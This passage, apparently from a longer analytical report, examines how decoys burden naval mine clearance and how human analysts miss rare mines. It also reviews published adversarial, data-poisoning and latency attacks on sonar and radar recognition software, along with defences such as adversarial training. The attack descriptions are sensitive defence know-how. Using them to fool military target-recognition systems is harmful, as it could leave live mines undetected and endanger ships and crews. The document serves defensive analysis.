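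How much a searcher gains by revising the plan during the search also depends on the false targets. A non-adaptive plan stays fixed, a semi-adaptive plan is recalculated at intervals, and a fully adaptive plan uses every piece of information as it arrives. A fully adaptive plan can't do worse on average than the others, but McCray found only one solved example in the literature, a problem of Dobbie's with two locations and one false target. In simulations by Stone, semi-adaptive plans reduced the average time to identify the target by up to 30%. The advantage was greatest when investigations took a long time and there were few false targets, so a crew facing many decoys would probably gain less.

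McCray went further and used the false targets as clues. The motivating case was the search for a crashed airliner's flight recorder, which probably lies in the debris field, so a patch with unusually many contacts is a good place to look. In more than 10,000 simulated searches with 15 to 20 false targets, a fixed plan found the target 51% of the time and a semi-adaptive plan 68%. Adding estimates based on the density of contacts raised the rate to 80%.

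McCray names mine warfare as another application, but the method needs a known relationship between the positions of the target and some of the false targets. Wreckage has such a relationship for physical reasons. With decoys, the clearance team would have to guess the relationship, and McCray warns that the gains depend on the assumed pattern being close to the real one.

All this theory concerns a search that ends when the searcher finds the target, but mine clearance has to continue because nobody knows how many mines there are. Henry Richardson reported that search theory had helped in the 1974 clearance of unexploded munitions from the Suez Canal, but he listed problems with multiple targets and false targets among those still unsolved in 1986. Later research is closer to the minehunter's problem. *Toward Real-Time Planning for Robotic Search* (2018), a Virginia Tech dissertation, deals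 with a robot that has limited time to search for an unknown number of stationary targets, with false alarms and a sensor whose performance varies from place to place.

If the crew has to inspect every contact eventually, the order makes little difference to the total time, but it matters when there is a deadline. Suppose the crew in the example has 60 hours instead of the 132 it needs. If it inspects contacts as it goes, it finishes about 45% of the area and finds about four mines, but knows nothing about the rest of the seabed. If it surveys everything first, it has 35 hours left for inspections, enough to inspect 70 of the 214 contacts and find about three mines.

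Inspecting each contact as it is found is the better plan by the usual measure of search theory. A commander might still prefer to survey the whole area first, because a map of all the contacts may reveal a route that avoids most of them. Such a route is fairly likely with 34 contacts but much less likely with 214, so decoys also make the survey-first plan less useful.

The theory also assumes that the searcher has a reasonable idea of where the target might be and carries out the plan as written. Dobbie observed that the effort applied almost always differs from the planned effort, often by a large amount, and that a searcher who doesn't record the difference can't properly estimate what remains. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) includes a proof that the true chance of detection approaches certainty as search time grows without limit, even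 if the searcher is mistaken about the target's position, provided the plan maximises the chance of detection at every moment by the searcher's own estimate. This result is reassuring about the method but offers little help to a crew that has only 60 hours to search.

### A simulated clearance with thirty vehicles

Thompson simulated a complete operation to study clearance time, and the results are informative about vehicles but include very little about false contacts. The simulated channel was 30 nautical miles long and 0.9 wide. Thirty uncrewed vehicles from the United States and its allies each searched one section in parallel tracks. They returned to the ship when their batteries ran low, and analysts there reviewed the sonar data. The vehicles then went back to inspect every mine-like contact, and ten teams of divers destroyed the mines.

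Thompson varied 66 factors. Sixty described the vehicles (12 for each of the five rows of sections), including their speed, battery life, number of passes and the skill of the analysts reading their data. Four described the divers, and the other two were the densities of mines and of harmless objects. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so Thompson used a design with 512 combinations spread evenly over the possibilities. The program ran each one 100 times with different random numbers.

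The average clearance took 238 hours, or almost ten days, and left 12.8% of the objects undetected. Average times for individual combinations of settings ranged from 70 to 475 hours. Chance also caused times to vary among runs with identical settings, with a standard deviation of up to about 19 hours. Of the factors a commander controls, track spacing and the number of passes had the greatest influence on time. When Thompson included factors outside the commander's control, the density of mines mattered most.

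The study can't show how much time false contacts use up, although it varied the density of harmless objects from 10 to 40 per square mile. In all 51,200 runs, the simulated analysts correctly classified every object they detected, so no vehicle wasted time inspecting a harmless one. Thompson thought this lack of errors was realistic, based on the word of a subject matter expert. That assumption may be fair for ordinary clutter on an easy seabed, but it fails for decoys convincing enough to be classified as mine-like.

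Thompson's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of decoys. At the highest densities, one of the larger sections held 15 mines and 60 harmless objects. If the analysts had reported all 60, the vehicle would have had 75 contacts to inspect instead of 15. At 10 minutes each, inspection would have taken 12.5 hours instead of 2.5. The simulated batteries lasted between 4 and 10 hours, so a job that fitted into one trip would have needed at least two, with another recovery, recharge and round of analysis.

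In a second scenario, six highly capable American vehicles cleared the same channel alone. They took about 60% longer than the thirty and left 22% of the objects undetected, compared with 6% for the larger force under the best plan Thompson found. The difference in time was small for a force one-fifth the size, partly because the six vehicles searched less thoroughly, making one pass over each track while some of the thirty made two or three. The dive teams, whose number did not change, also accounted for part of the total time in both cases. Thompson's comparison supports using more vehicles, but it doesn't isolate the effect of k.

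Thompson describes an earlier simulation, Kim (2002), that included false alarms, though for ships crossing a minefield rather than clearing one. The simulated ship had a sensor that warned of mines ahead but did not distinguish them from other objects. On a cluttered seabed, the ship kept changing course to avoid harmless objects, so it spent longer in the minefield and was more likely to set off a mine.

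### Running out of neutralisers

Because the simulated analysts made no mistakes, Thompson suggested that future work look at dropping the inspection stage when time is short and sending divers straight to every mine-like contact. This would waste few charges if nearly every such contact were a mine, but nearly all of them if the contacts were mostly decoys.

The choice comes down to a comparison of times. Let n be the time to neutralise one object and q the share of contacts that are mines. If one team does all the work, identifying first takes c·t + q·c·n, and destroying everything takes c·n. Identifying first is therefore quicker whenever

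t < (1 − q)·n

When n, the time needed to destroy an object, is one hour, the shortest time in Thompson's simulation, inspecting objects first saves time in the example without decoys if each inspection takes less than about 43 minutes. With decoys, the limit rises to about 57 minutes. More decoys strengthen the case for inspecting objects before destroying them, even though there are many more objects to inspect.

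Inspecting contacts first has an even greater advantage when the supply of charges is limited. Thompson's dive teams carried between three and six charges on each trip and rested for at least 8 hours before the next. In the example with decoys, a crew that identifies objects first needs about 10 charges, which one team can carry in two trips at six per trip. A crew that destroys every contact needs 214 charges and 36 trips, which would take one team about three weeks at Thompson's most favourable rates. The crew that identifies objects first would finish in just over five days, including the 107 hours of inspections.

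Some neutralisers are small vehicles that can be used only once. Thompson describes one of these, SeaFox, which destroys itself along with the mine, and a reusable vehicle that places a charge. Both have cameras, so an operator who recognises a decoy need not use a charge on it. But Thompson notes that a crew may rule an object harmless only after seeing it, and that operators of the reusable vehicle place a charge if they remain unsure. In murky water, where the camera may not show what the object is, a decoy can therefore take as much time and equipment to clear as a mine.

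Suppose that a ship carries 40 single-use neutralisers and has to use them without identification. Without decoys, it can destroy all 34 contacts and have six left. With decoys, it runs out after 40 of the 214, and if it took them in random order it will have destroyed about two of the ten mines. The other 174 contacts then have to wait for a resupply, and the crew still doesn't know which of them are dangerous. (Ranking the contacts would improve on random order if the software could tell mines from decoys even slightly.)

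*Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets* (Kalbaugh, 1993) considers a searcher who must decide at once, from imperfect sensor data, whether a contact is the target. Committing to a contact ends the search. McCray suggests that the model fits a missile choosing between a target and a decoy. A single-use neutraliser resembles that missile, but the ship has more than one and must deal with every mine. Each wrong commitment uses up a neutraliser, and the search has to continue.

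One aim of Sam Richardson's 2004 patent was to save neutralisers. A cheap, untethered vehicle would inspect the contacts, leave the harmless ones and release an acoustic beacon beside each mine. A separate, costly vehicle carrying explosives would later home in on the beacon. Because this second vehicle would travel only to identified mines, extra decoys would add hours of inspection but would not use up more charges.

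## How live mines are missed among decoys

Decoys use up hours and charges, but the greater danger is that the crew will declare the channel clear while a live mine remains in it. The crew may raise the detection threshold to shorten the list of contacts, or run out of time before inspecting them all. Human analysts may overlook mines because mines are rare. Software retrained on decoys may learn to dismiss mines that look like them.

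### Raising the detection threshold

In the invented example, one inspection vehicle would need 107 hours to check the 214 contacts. The quickest way to shorten the list is to raise the detection threshold. Suppose the software reports 70% of mines, 1% of clutter and 45% of decoys at a higher threshold.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines reported | 9.5 | 7 |
| Clutter reported | 24.5 | 4.9 |
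| Decoys reported | 180 | 90 |
| Total contacts | 214 | 102 |
| Inspection time (hours) | 107 | 51 |
| Mines missed, on average | 0.5 | 3 |
| Residual risk for one transit | 2.5% | 14% |

The change saves 56 hours. Only about one in 45 of the contacts that drop off the list is a mine, and the share of mines among the remaining contacts rises from 4.4% to 6.9%. By that measure the list has improved, even though the crew now misses six times as many mines. Without decoys, the same change would save only 11 hours, so the crew would have much less reason to make it.

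The last row of the table comes from a simple formula. Let m be the chance that clearance misses a given mine, p the chance that a passing ship sets off a given mine that is still there, and n the number of mines at the start. The residual risk is

R = 1 − (1 − m·p)^n

A mine harms the ship only if the crew misses it and the ship then sets it off, which has probability m·p. If the mines are independent, the ship gets past all n safely with probability (1 − m·p)^n. With n = 10 and p = 0.05, the risk of harm is 1 − 0.9975^10, or about 2.5%, at the original threshold and 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%, at the higher one. With no clearance, the risk would be 40%.

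This calculation assumes that the crew recognises and neutralises every mine on its list. It also requires n, the number of mines, which nobody knows and planners have to estimate from intelligence and experience. With 20 mines instead of ten, the risk at the higher threshold would be 26%. In *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, an essay from the US Navy's mine warfare laboratory, Rosenthal quotes the statistician Fred Huffer, who would be very surprised if full-time mine-clearance professionals "had no genuine prior knowledge". Rosenthal also defines risk more narrowly, as the chance that a mine damages the ship badly enough to end its mission.

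The risk grows with traffic. If 20 ships follow one another and each has the same 5% chance of setting off each remaining mine, the chance that at least one sets off a mine is about 28% at the original threshold and 88% at the higher one. Some mines also count ships and let a certain number pass before they fire, so a few safe transits are weak evidence that no mines remain. *Evaluation of mine threat*, a NATO research report by Redmayne, gives methods for including ship counts when estimating the threat before and after clearance.

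The remedy is to choose the threshold from the acceptable risk and then see how long the list is. Solving the formula for m gives

m = (1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)) / p

If the commander will accept a 5% risk, m can be at most about 10%, so the software has to report at least about 90% of the mines. The original threshold meets that standard, but the higher one doesn't. In practice, the hard part is knowing what share of the mines the software reports on this seabed.

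### Running out of time

A crew that keeps the low threshold may still run out of time before finishing its list. *A new risk model for mine counter operations* (Craig, 2020) describes the 2003 clearance of the Khawr Abd Allah, a waterway leading to Iraq. Planners estimated that the job would take about four weeks, but the crews had 24 hours because a British ship was waiting to deliver humanitarian supplies. Decoys didn't cause the delay there, but the case shows that a deadline can allow far less time than a clearance needs.

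In the example, a crew with 60 hours would finish well within that time if there were no decoys, leaving a risk of 2.5%. With decoys, it would need 132 hours to finish. If it surveys the whole area first, it then has time to inspect 70 of the 214 contacts, and the risk is about 30% if it picks them at random. If it inspects contacts as it finds them, it finishes 45% of the area and the risk is about 25%.

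The deadline also changes the case for a higher threshold. With 102 contacts on the list instead of 214, the crew that surveys first would inspect 70 of the 102 and reduce the risk to about 23%. It would miss some mines because of the threshold, but it would waste less time on decoys. Keeping the low threshold and inspecting the highest-scoring contacts first would give the same benefit, and it is the better choice because the other contacts stay on the list as unfinished work.

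Where the water is wide enough, an even better remedy is to clear less of it. Suppose the crew spends its 60 hours on a lane covering 45% of the channel's width, and ships then keep to that lane. Each mine in the lane is more likely to be close to a ship's path than a mine in the full channel was, but the lane contains fewer mines. The two effects roughly cancel, and the risk is again about 2.5%. Mines just outside the lane may still be near enough to fire, so the crew has to clear a margin on each side, and ships have to navigate accurately.

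The commander can only make this choice if the crew's report shows where it has and hasn't worked. The traditional NATO measure, percentage clearance, averages the chance of clearing a mine over the whole area. Here it would be about 43%, which doesn't show that the crew has probably removed 95% of the mines in one lane but hasn't worked in the rest of the area.

### Analysts and rare targets

Even someone who examines every contact may mistake a mine for something harmless. People searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

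In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could not change their answers. They missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% in the same three conditions.

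So in many of the misses, the person saw the tool but had already answered that there was none. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect once people can correct themselves. But ten people are too few to establish that, and the miss rate in that group still more than doubled.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect and clarified its cause. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift in how much evidence they required was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

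The shift was greater when the experimenters told people after every answer whether it was right. A minehunting analyst also gets feedback when contacts turn out to be decoys, but usually hours later and for many contacts at once. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback given only after a block of trials, though all their evidence on that point came from a single publication. They also describe experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite, widening a category as its members became rarer. It is therefore hard to predict how strongly an analyst would react.

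Whether decoys make targets rarer depends on the analyst's task. If the task is to mark everything mine-like, decoys count as targets, and targets become more common. Peltier, Guillory and colleagues tested a similar situation in *The Low Prevalence Effect with Random Motion Stimuli in a Visual Search* (2025), partly with sonar operators in mind. Online volunteers looked for a letter T among moving shapes. When the T appeared in 10% of displays and was the only target, they found it 25% of the time. Adding a different target in another 40% of displays raised this to 44%. But they also reported a target in 31% of displays with no target, up from 12%, so some of the extra successes were probably guesses.

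If the analyst instead has to judge which mine-like contacts are real mines, decoys make the targets much rarer. In the example, mines fall from 28% of the list to 4.4%, between the two lower rates that Fleck and Mitroff tested. Suppose the analyst wrongly dismisses a quarter of the mines on the list, about midway between the 19% and 31% that their volunteers missed. Then m rises from 5% to about 29%, and the residual risk rises to about 13%, nearly as high as raising the threshold would make it.

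An analyst who studies one contact for several minutes should do better than those volunteers, who answered in under three seconds on average, but experience and care don't seem to remove the problem. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert readers of breast X-rays missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers when many of the images contained one.

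People are also more likely to miss a type of target that rarely appears. In an airport-screening game that Mitroff studied, players looked for 78 kinds of banned item. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that they spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who regularly finds one type of mine could therefore still overlook another that is rare.

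Studies with sonar displays are fewer, and they don't test rarity directly. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Development of a Human Performance Model*, Barrett (2008) asked 31 students and members of the public to compare old and new side-scan images and circle anything added. Each of the ten new images contained two additional objects. Participants found 58% of them at the lowest of six levels of clutter, 89% at the third and 52% at the highest. Barrett had expected a steady decline as clutter increased. But participants found one type of object far more easily than the other two, and the types were unevenly spread across the levels, so the experiment can't show whether clutter matters.

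The differences between participants were clearer, with some finding nearly every new object and others almost none. When Barrett added each participant's identity to a statistical model of the results, the share of wrong predictions fell from 39% to 16%. A crew might gain more from learning which of its analysts are good at the task than from any general rule about clutter.

Operators also adjust their standards for reporting a contact to what they think is at stake. Wylie and Mackie (*Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, 1972) surveyed 119 sonar operators and 99 officers from US destroyers, who were hunting submarines rather than mines. Their readiness to report a contact depended mainly on how serious they thought a miss or a delay would be. They disagreed widely about how serious a false contact was in wartime, with 55% saying it was most serious then and 28% saying it was least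 serious.

Wylie and Mackie gave 18 experienced operators the same three-hour detection task twice, a week apart. The second time, a uniformed commander told them that the data were real and important. For one type of signal, false reports fell by 50% and correct reports fell by 4%, while for the other, false reports fell by 31% and correct reports rose by 20%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the operators saw the same material both times.

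One way to help searchers miss fewer rare targets is to show them targets more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 extra displays to a search of 250 ordinary ones. For 50 participants, the extra displays were scattered through the search and all held a target. For another 52, they came in one block halfway through and half held a target. After answering each extra display, participants learned whether it had held a target and, if so, where. Both groups found more of the targets in the ordinary displays than they did in a search without the extra displays, with hardly any more false alarms. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Minehunters could insert images of known mines among an analyst's contacts and also use them to measure how many that analyst misses.

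The inserted mines would have to resemble the ones in the water. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues found that inserting targets mainly helped people find targets that looked like the inserted ones. Adding a second analyst may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. Mind wandering may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame it for most misses. If they are right, shorter shifts should help too.

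Crews can also change how much they ask of the analyst. *On human perception and automatic target recognition* compares several ways of dividing the work between people and software, using results from a real mine search at sea. When decoys are present, it is probably safest to let an analyst move a contact up the inspection list but not remove it based on a sonar image alone.

### Retraining the software on decoys

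After an operation, engineers can label each object the crew inspected as a mine or as harmless and retrain the software on those labels, hoping that it will stop reporting decoys. If the decoys closely resemble mines, the software may stop reporting those mines too.

In the example, the inspections produce about 9.5 images of mines and 180 of decoys. If the two look identical on sonar and engineers train a network on these images alone, common error measures are lowest when the network gives every image a score of about 9.5/189.5, or 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the software would then be right 95% of the time but would dismiss every mine along with every decoy, even though all the training labels were correct.

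A large existing collection of mine images limits the damage, but only if enough of the mines look like the decoys. Suppose the collection holds 1,660 mine images. If all of them looked like the decoys, adding 180 decoy images would lower the best score only to 0.90. If only 40 did, the best score would fall to 0.18, and the software would start to miss mines of that type while still recognising the others.

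An overall detection rate could easily hide the problem. Suppose five of the ten mines are of the type the decoys resemble, and the retrained software reports 20% of these and 95% of the rest. It would miss about four mines, and the residual risk would be nearly 20%. But if only one in 20 mines in the test set were of that type, the measured detection rate would still be about 91%.

Missed mines can also contaminate the training data. If engineers treat everything the software didn't report as harmless, the three mines missed at the higher threshold go into the next training set as examples of clutter or empty seabed. The software then learns from its own mistakes as though they were correct. Engineers can avoid this by using the "harmless" label only for objects that somebody has inspected.

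In data poisoning, an adversary plants or alters training examples so that a model learns the wrong patterns. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) raise this possibility for missile-defence radar in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. An adversary may control what the radar observes during tests, and those observations may later become training data. Whoever lays a minefield has similar control over what is recorded by the sonar used to clear it.

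Goodwin and colleagues describe a risk rather than an incident, and their experiments dealt with altered inputs, not poisoned training data. The argument about seabed decoys rests on how training works rather than on a documented case. Engineers can still guard against the risk with little effort by testing retrained software separately on each known type of mine before using it, especially the types that the decoys resemble.

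## Attacks on sonar recognition software in published research

Most research on deceiving recognition software concerns adversarial examples rather than data poisoning. To create an adversarial example, the attacker slightly alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong, without interfering with the model's training.

Attacks on sonar recognition software can cut its accuracy from above 90% to almost nothing. But the studies described here altered data inside a computer and put nothing on the seabed, so their figures are much weaker evidence about minefields than they appear to be.

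### How a small change can alter the score

Suppose a patch x shows a mine, and its score f(x; θ) is well above the detection threshold t. An adversarial example is a patch x + δ, where δ is a small change chosen so that f(x + δ; θ) falls below t. A person looking at the altered patch would still see the mine. An attacker could also alter a patch of empty seabed so that its score rises above t.

Small changes can have a large effect because a patch contains so many pixels. In a hypothetical patch of 10,000 pixels, changing any one pixel's brightness by 1% moves the score by only 0.00005. If every pixel is changed by 1% and all the changes push the score the same way, they move it by 0.5, enough to lower a mine's score from 0.8 to 0.3. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.005. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows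 why software that copes well with ordinary noise can still fail when an attacker chooses how to change each pixel.

### Altered images, altered echoes and physical objects

An attacker could interfere at three points: the stored image, the sound that reaches the sonar, or the seabed itself.

Changing the pixels of a stored image is a digital attack. It gives the attacker complete control over the input, but at sea it would require access to the vehicle's computer or the crew's data. Someone with that access could probably delete the image or the contact list instead, so ordinary computer security matters more against this attack than the design of the recognition network.

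A signal attack changes what the sensor receives. *SoundFence* (2021) examined false echoes sent to the ultrasonic sensors that cars use to detect nearby obstacles. In some circumstances, an attacker with modest equipment could inject them steadily. The proposed defence analyses side echoes and varies the timing of the sensor's pulses, which makes a false echo harder to synchronise. To attack a minehunting vehicle this way, an attacker would need a working transmitter in the water at the right time, whereas a decoy needs no power or timing.

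Radar researchers have tested software on this kind of deception. Synthetic aperture radar builds images from successive radio echoes, much as synthetic aperture sonar does with sound. In *SATEN*, Doom, Szul and Borth (2023) studied images in which the expected echoes of a vehicle had been added to those of the background. Networks trained only on real vehicles classified the virtual ones poorly. After special training, a network distinguished real images from spoofed ones more than 99.9% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the network had learned from examples of the deception it was tested on, and a crew facing a new deception would not have such examples.

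In a physical attack, an attacker places or modifies an object so that the software misreads the resulting image. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) defines physical adversarial examples as ones that still work after the victim's sensor has imaged them, so by that standard a successful digital attack is only a first step toward a physical one.

### The sonar studies

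Few researchers have studied attacks on sonar recognition software. In their 2024 survey, Aubard and colleagues counted four papers on such attacks and found none that used formal verification to prove that a sonar network would withstand a given amount of noise.

The earliest of the four papers, *Training with Noise Adversarial Network* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), is about defence. It describes training an object detector on sonar images while a second network learned to add noise that made detection harder. The survey reports a gain of 8.9% in mean average precision, the usual summary score for detectors.

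Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, tried to make the attack more faithful to sonar. They used the Lambertian model, a simple rule for how a rough surface scatters sound arriving at different angles. Their method breaks a side-scan image into three parameters of that model, alters them and rebuilds the image. A one-step version reduced the accuracy of a well-trained network, ResNet-101, to 7.31% on a three-class image collection, and a version that repeated the step reduced it to zero. Random guessing would get about a third right if the classes were equally common, but the network scored lower because the alterations are chosen to cause wrong answers.

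The rebuilt images follow a rule about sound, so they are more realistic than images with arbitrary pixel changes. But parameters that produce the right image may not describe an object that anyone could build, or one that would look the same from another direction.

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) covers a different kind of sonar, passive sonar, which only listens. The researchers tested four networks that recognised types of ship from their noise. They altered spectrograms, pictures of how the sound's frequencies change over time. Before the attacks, the networks were right more than 90% of the time on one collection of recordings and about 78% on another. Under the stronger attacks, accuracy fell below 25% and 20% respectively.

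The network that did best on unaltered recordings was the most vulnerable to attack. The weakest one-step attack that Feng and colleagues tabulated left it 15.9% accurate, while an older design was still 84.5% accurate. A more compressed description of the sound helped against weak attacks but much less against strong ones. The accuracies on unaltered recordings may be inflated, because the researchers cut each recording into five-second pieces before dividing the pieces between training and testing, so pieces of the same recording could have ended up in both.

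In *ROSAR* (2024), the study with the setup closest to a minehunting vehicle's, Aubard, Antal and colleagues tested a detector compact enough for a small underwater vehicle to carry. They used side-scan images of harbour walls in Portugal, collected by such a vehicle, and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make the detector miss a wall it had found. For half of the detections, changing each pixel by 0.73% of its brightness or less was enough.

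| Study | Data | Result of the attack | Result of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Jiang and Yu | Side-scan images in three classes | Accuracy fell to 7.31% or 0% | Retraining made the network more robust |
| Feng and colleagues | Recordings of ship noise | Accuracy fell from over 90% to under 25%, and from 78% to under 20% | A different input format helped against weak attacks |
| Aubard and colleagues | Side-scan images of harbour walls | Half of detections failed at pixel changes of 0.73% or less | Retraining raised that figure to 1.37% but lost many true detections |

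### From the image file to the seabed

A digital attacker sets each pixel of a sonar image separately, whereas an object on the seabed affects only the pixels in its highlight and shadow, and perhaps those showing the ground close by. It also affects all of them at once. *PBCAT* (2025), a study of defences for camera software, calls changing every pixel of an image impractical in the physical world.

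The object also has to work from directions and ranges its maker can't choose, and its highlight and shadow change with each one. Horsley and colleagues found that even without an attack, a network's internal descriptions of the same seabed agreed poorly between passes. A change that depends on precise pixel values is unlikely to survive that much variation. The surrounding seabed also adds texture to the image, and the software alters the image again before scoring it.

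An object that escapes detection in 20% of images, a generous assumption for the attacker, would escape detection on all three passes less than 1% of the time if the views were independent. The true figure would be higher because the object and the software stay the same, making the views only partly independent. Each pass from a new direction still improves the crew's chance of detecting the object.

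An attack that works on the network it was designed against may not work on another one either. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), researchers tested a printable patch for the hull of an uncrewed boat against camera software. Designed with full access to the software, the patch hid the boat from one detector in 6 of 33 images and from another in 8 of 35. Against a different type of detector that was not used in the design, it hid the boat in only 5% to 8% of images. It never made the software label the boat as something harmless.

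With so few images, the rates are uncertain. Six out of 33 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 34%. Glare and spray also raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, so real conditions don't always favour the defender. According to the study, however, ordinary physical disguise, such as making a hostile boat look harmless, is the more severe threat. The same is probably true on the seabed, because a decoy's maker needs to know what a mine looks like on sonar but doesn't need a copy of the navy's software.

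Weak results from digital attacks wouldn't prove that a system is safe. Digital tests usually limit the attacker to changes too small for people to notice, but the maker of a physical object has no such limit. An unusual object could produce an image unlike anything in the training data and get a low score without careful calculation.

A physically convincing test would have to image a real object with the sonar in question, from many directions and ranges and on more than one type of seabed. The researchers would then run the images through software that the object's designer had never had access to. They would also need to test a plain object of about the same size, because the software misses some ordinary objects too. Radar research has been moving slowly towards such tests. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object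 Detection*, criticise existing attacks on radar software for neglecting physical constraints, and claim only "strong potential" for a physical version of their own attack.

### Phantom objects and processing time

Some attacks are meant to slow the software down while leaving its answers correct. They usually exploit the way a detector removes duplicates. A typical detector draws many overlapping boxes around the same object. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes those that overlap it too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In the worst case it compares every pair of boxes, so the work grows with the square of their number. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million.

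*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) showed that one fixed pattern of pixel changes could fill camera images with phantom objects and slow non-maximum suppression, the routine that removes duplicate detections. The detector still found the real objects, so a check on accuracy alone might miss the attack. According to *Overload* (2023), the routine takes negligible time on powerful graphics processors but significant time on the small computers that vehicles carry.

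Later tests have made the threat look smaller. *TrackFlood* (2026) cites a re-evaluation called EVADE, in which several published attacks lost most of their effect on other hardware or software versions. The rest of the system could often tolerate the delays that remained. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether the whole system fails depends on both the size of the slowdown and how much time the system has to spare.

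An attack that delayed the analysis of every image by two seconds could be disastrous for a car in traffic, but a minehunting vehicle has much more time. In the study by Steiniger and colleagues, the sonar would have needed a minute to collect each image, and the slower processor took about five seconds to analyse it. With a two-second delay, the processor would still finish before the next image was ready. Even if the crew analysed everything after the mission, a 25-hour survey at one image a minute would produce 1,500 images, and the attack would add 50 minutes.

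In the earlier example, 200 decoys added 90 hours. A half-hour inspection takes as long as 900 two-second delays. The decoys would not overload the duplicate-removal routine, because 200 objects spread over 1,500 images add only a few boxes to any one image.

Phantoms would take up vehicle time if they stayed on the contact list and the crew sent a vehicle to inspect each one. Unlike a decoy, a phantom that exists only in the image data should disappear on a second sonar pass, so another pass would remove many of them.

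The main published defence is to limit how much processing the software does on each image. Gu and colleagues distinguish between capping the candidates that enter a computationally intensive step and capping the results that leave it, and only capping the candidates prevents the overload. In minehunting, any cap could cause the software to discard a real mine, for example if it keeps the 500 highest-scoring boxes and phantoms fill the list. A person should therefore review any image that reaches the cap, or the area should be surveyed again. Crews can also monitor processing time, since a sudden increase may reveal an attack that leaves the detections unchanged.

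Engineers can also change the detector. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains detectors to resist these attacks on small computers, and describes its method as the first specialised defence of this kind. Some newer detectors don't need non-maximum suppression, but *TrackFlood* found that the next step, tracking objects between images, can then become the weak point. Objects on the seabed don't move, so minehunting software can match contacts between passes without the split-second deadline that a car's software faces.

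### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against wrong answers is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacks as well as on ordinary images. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label for patch x, L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part finds the allowed change to each training image that makes L largest, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average of these L values. In practice the inner search is approximate, so training does not guarantee protection against attacks the search missed.

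In the ROSAR study, adversarial training raised the median pixel change needed to defeat a detection from 0.73% to 1.37%. The abstract's improvement of "up to 1.85%" comes from a separate test with darkened lines, which imitate lost sonar data. Half of the detections could withstand darkening of up to about 4.6% before retraining and up to about 6.4% afterwards. The 1.85% figure is the difference between these two limits and does not measure how many walls the detector found.

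On clean images, the original detector found 82% of the labelled objects and raised 76 false alarms, while the version trained against changes to every pixel found 54% and raised 15. The retrained version therefore missed about 70 more objects and raised 61 fewer false alarms. In mine clearance, the extra missed objects would matter far more than the avoided false alarms. With ten mines and a 5% chance of setting off each one that remains, finding 54% of them instead of 82% would raise the risk of setting off at least one from about 9% to 21%.

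The detection threshold may explain part of the loss. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, rose slightly from 0.64 to 0.68, so retraining may mainly have lowered the detector's confidence scores. Lowering the threshold could then recover some of the lost detections, but with more false alarms. Anyone adopting the method would need to choose the threshold again after retraining and measure how many known mines the software finds.

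*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a study of ships' recognition systems, found a smaller drawback to adversarial training, which slightly reduced accuracy on normal images.

Adversarial training also depends on choosing the right kind of changes to train against. *PBCAT* warns that training against small changes to every pixel may work poorly against physical attacks, which make large changes in one place. The survey *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports that suitable examples are hard to produce under water, and that natural changes in the sea confuse defences that look for statistically unusual inputs.

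Neither ordinary retraining nor adversarial training enables a classifier to distinguish a mine from a decoy that looks identical on sonar, because no choice of model parameters can give identical image patches different labels. Adding perturbations to the training images doesn't change this.

Training a network to ignore small changes in an image can even make matters worse when the decoy is slightly imperfect. Suppose the decoy's image differs from a mine's by 1% in every pixel. An ordinary network might learn to use that difference, but a network trained to give the same answer for any change of up to 1.37% has to ignore it, because the decoy counts as a slightly altered picture of a mine. With a good decoy, the training removes sensitivity to the only differences in the image that could distinguish it from a mine.

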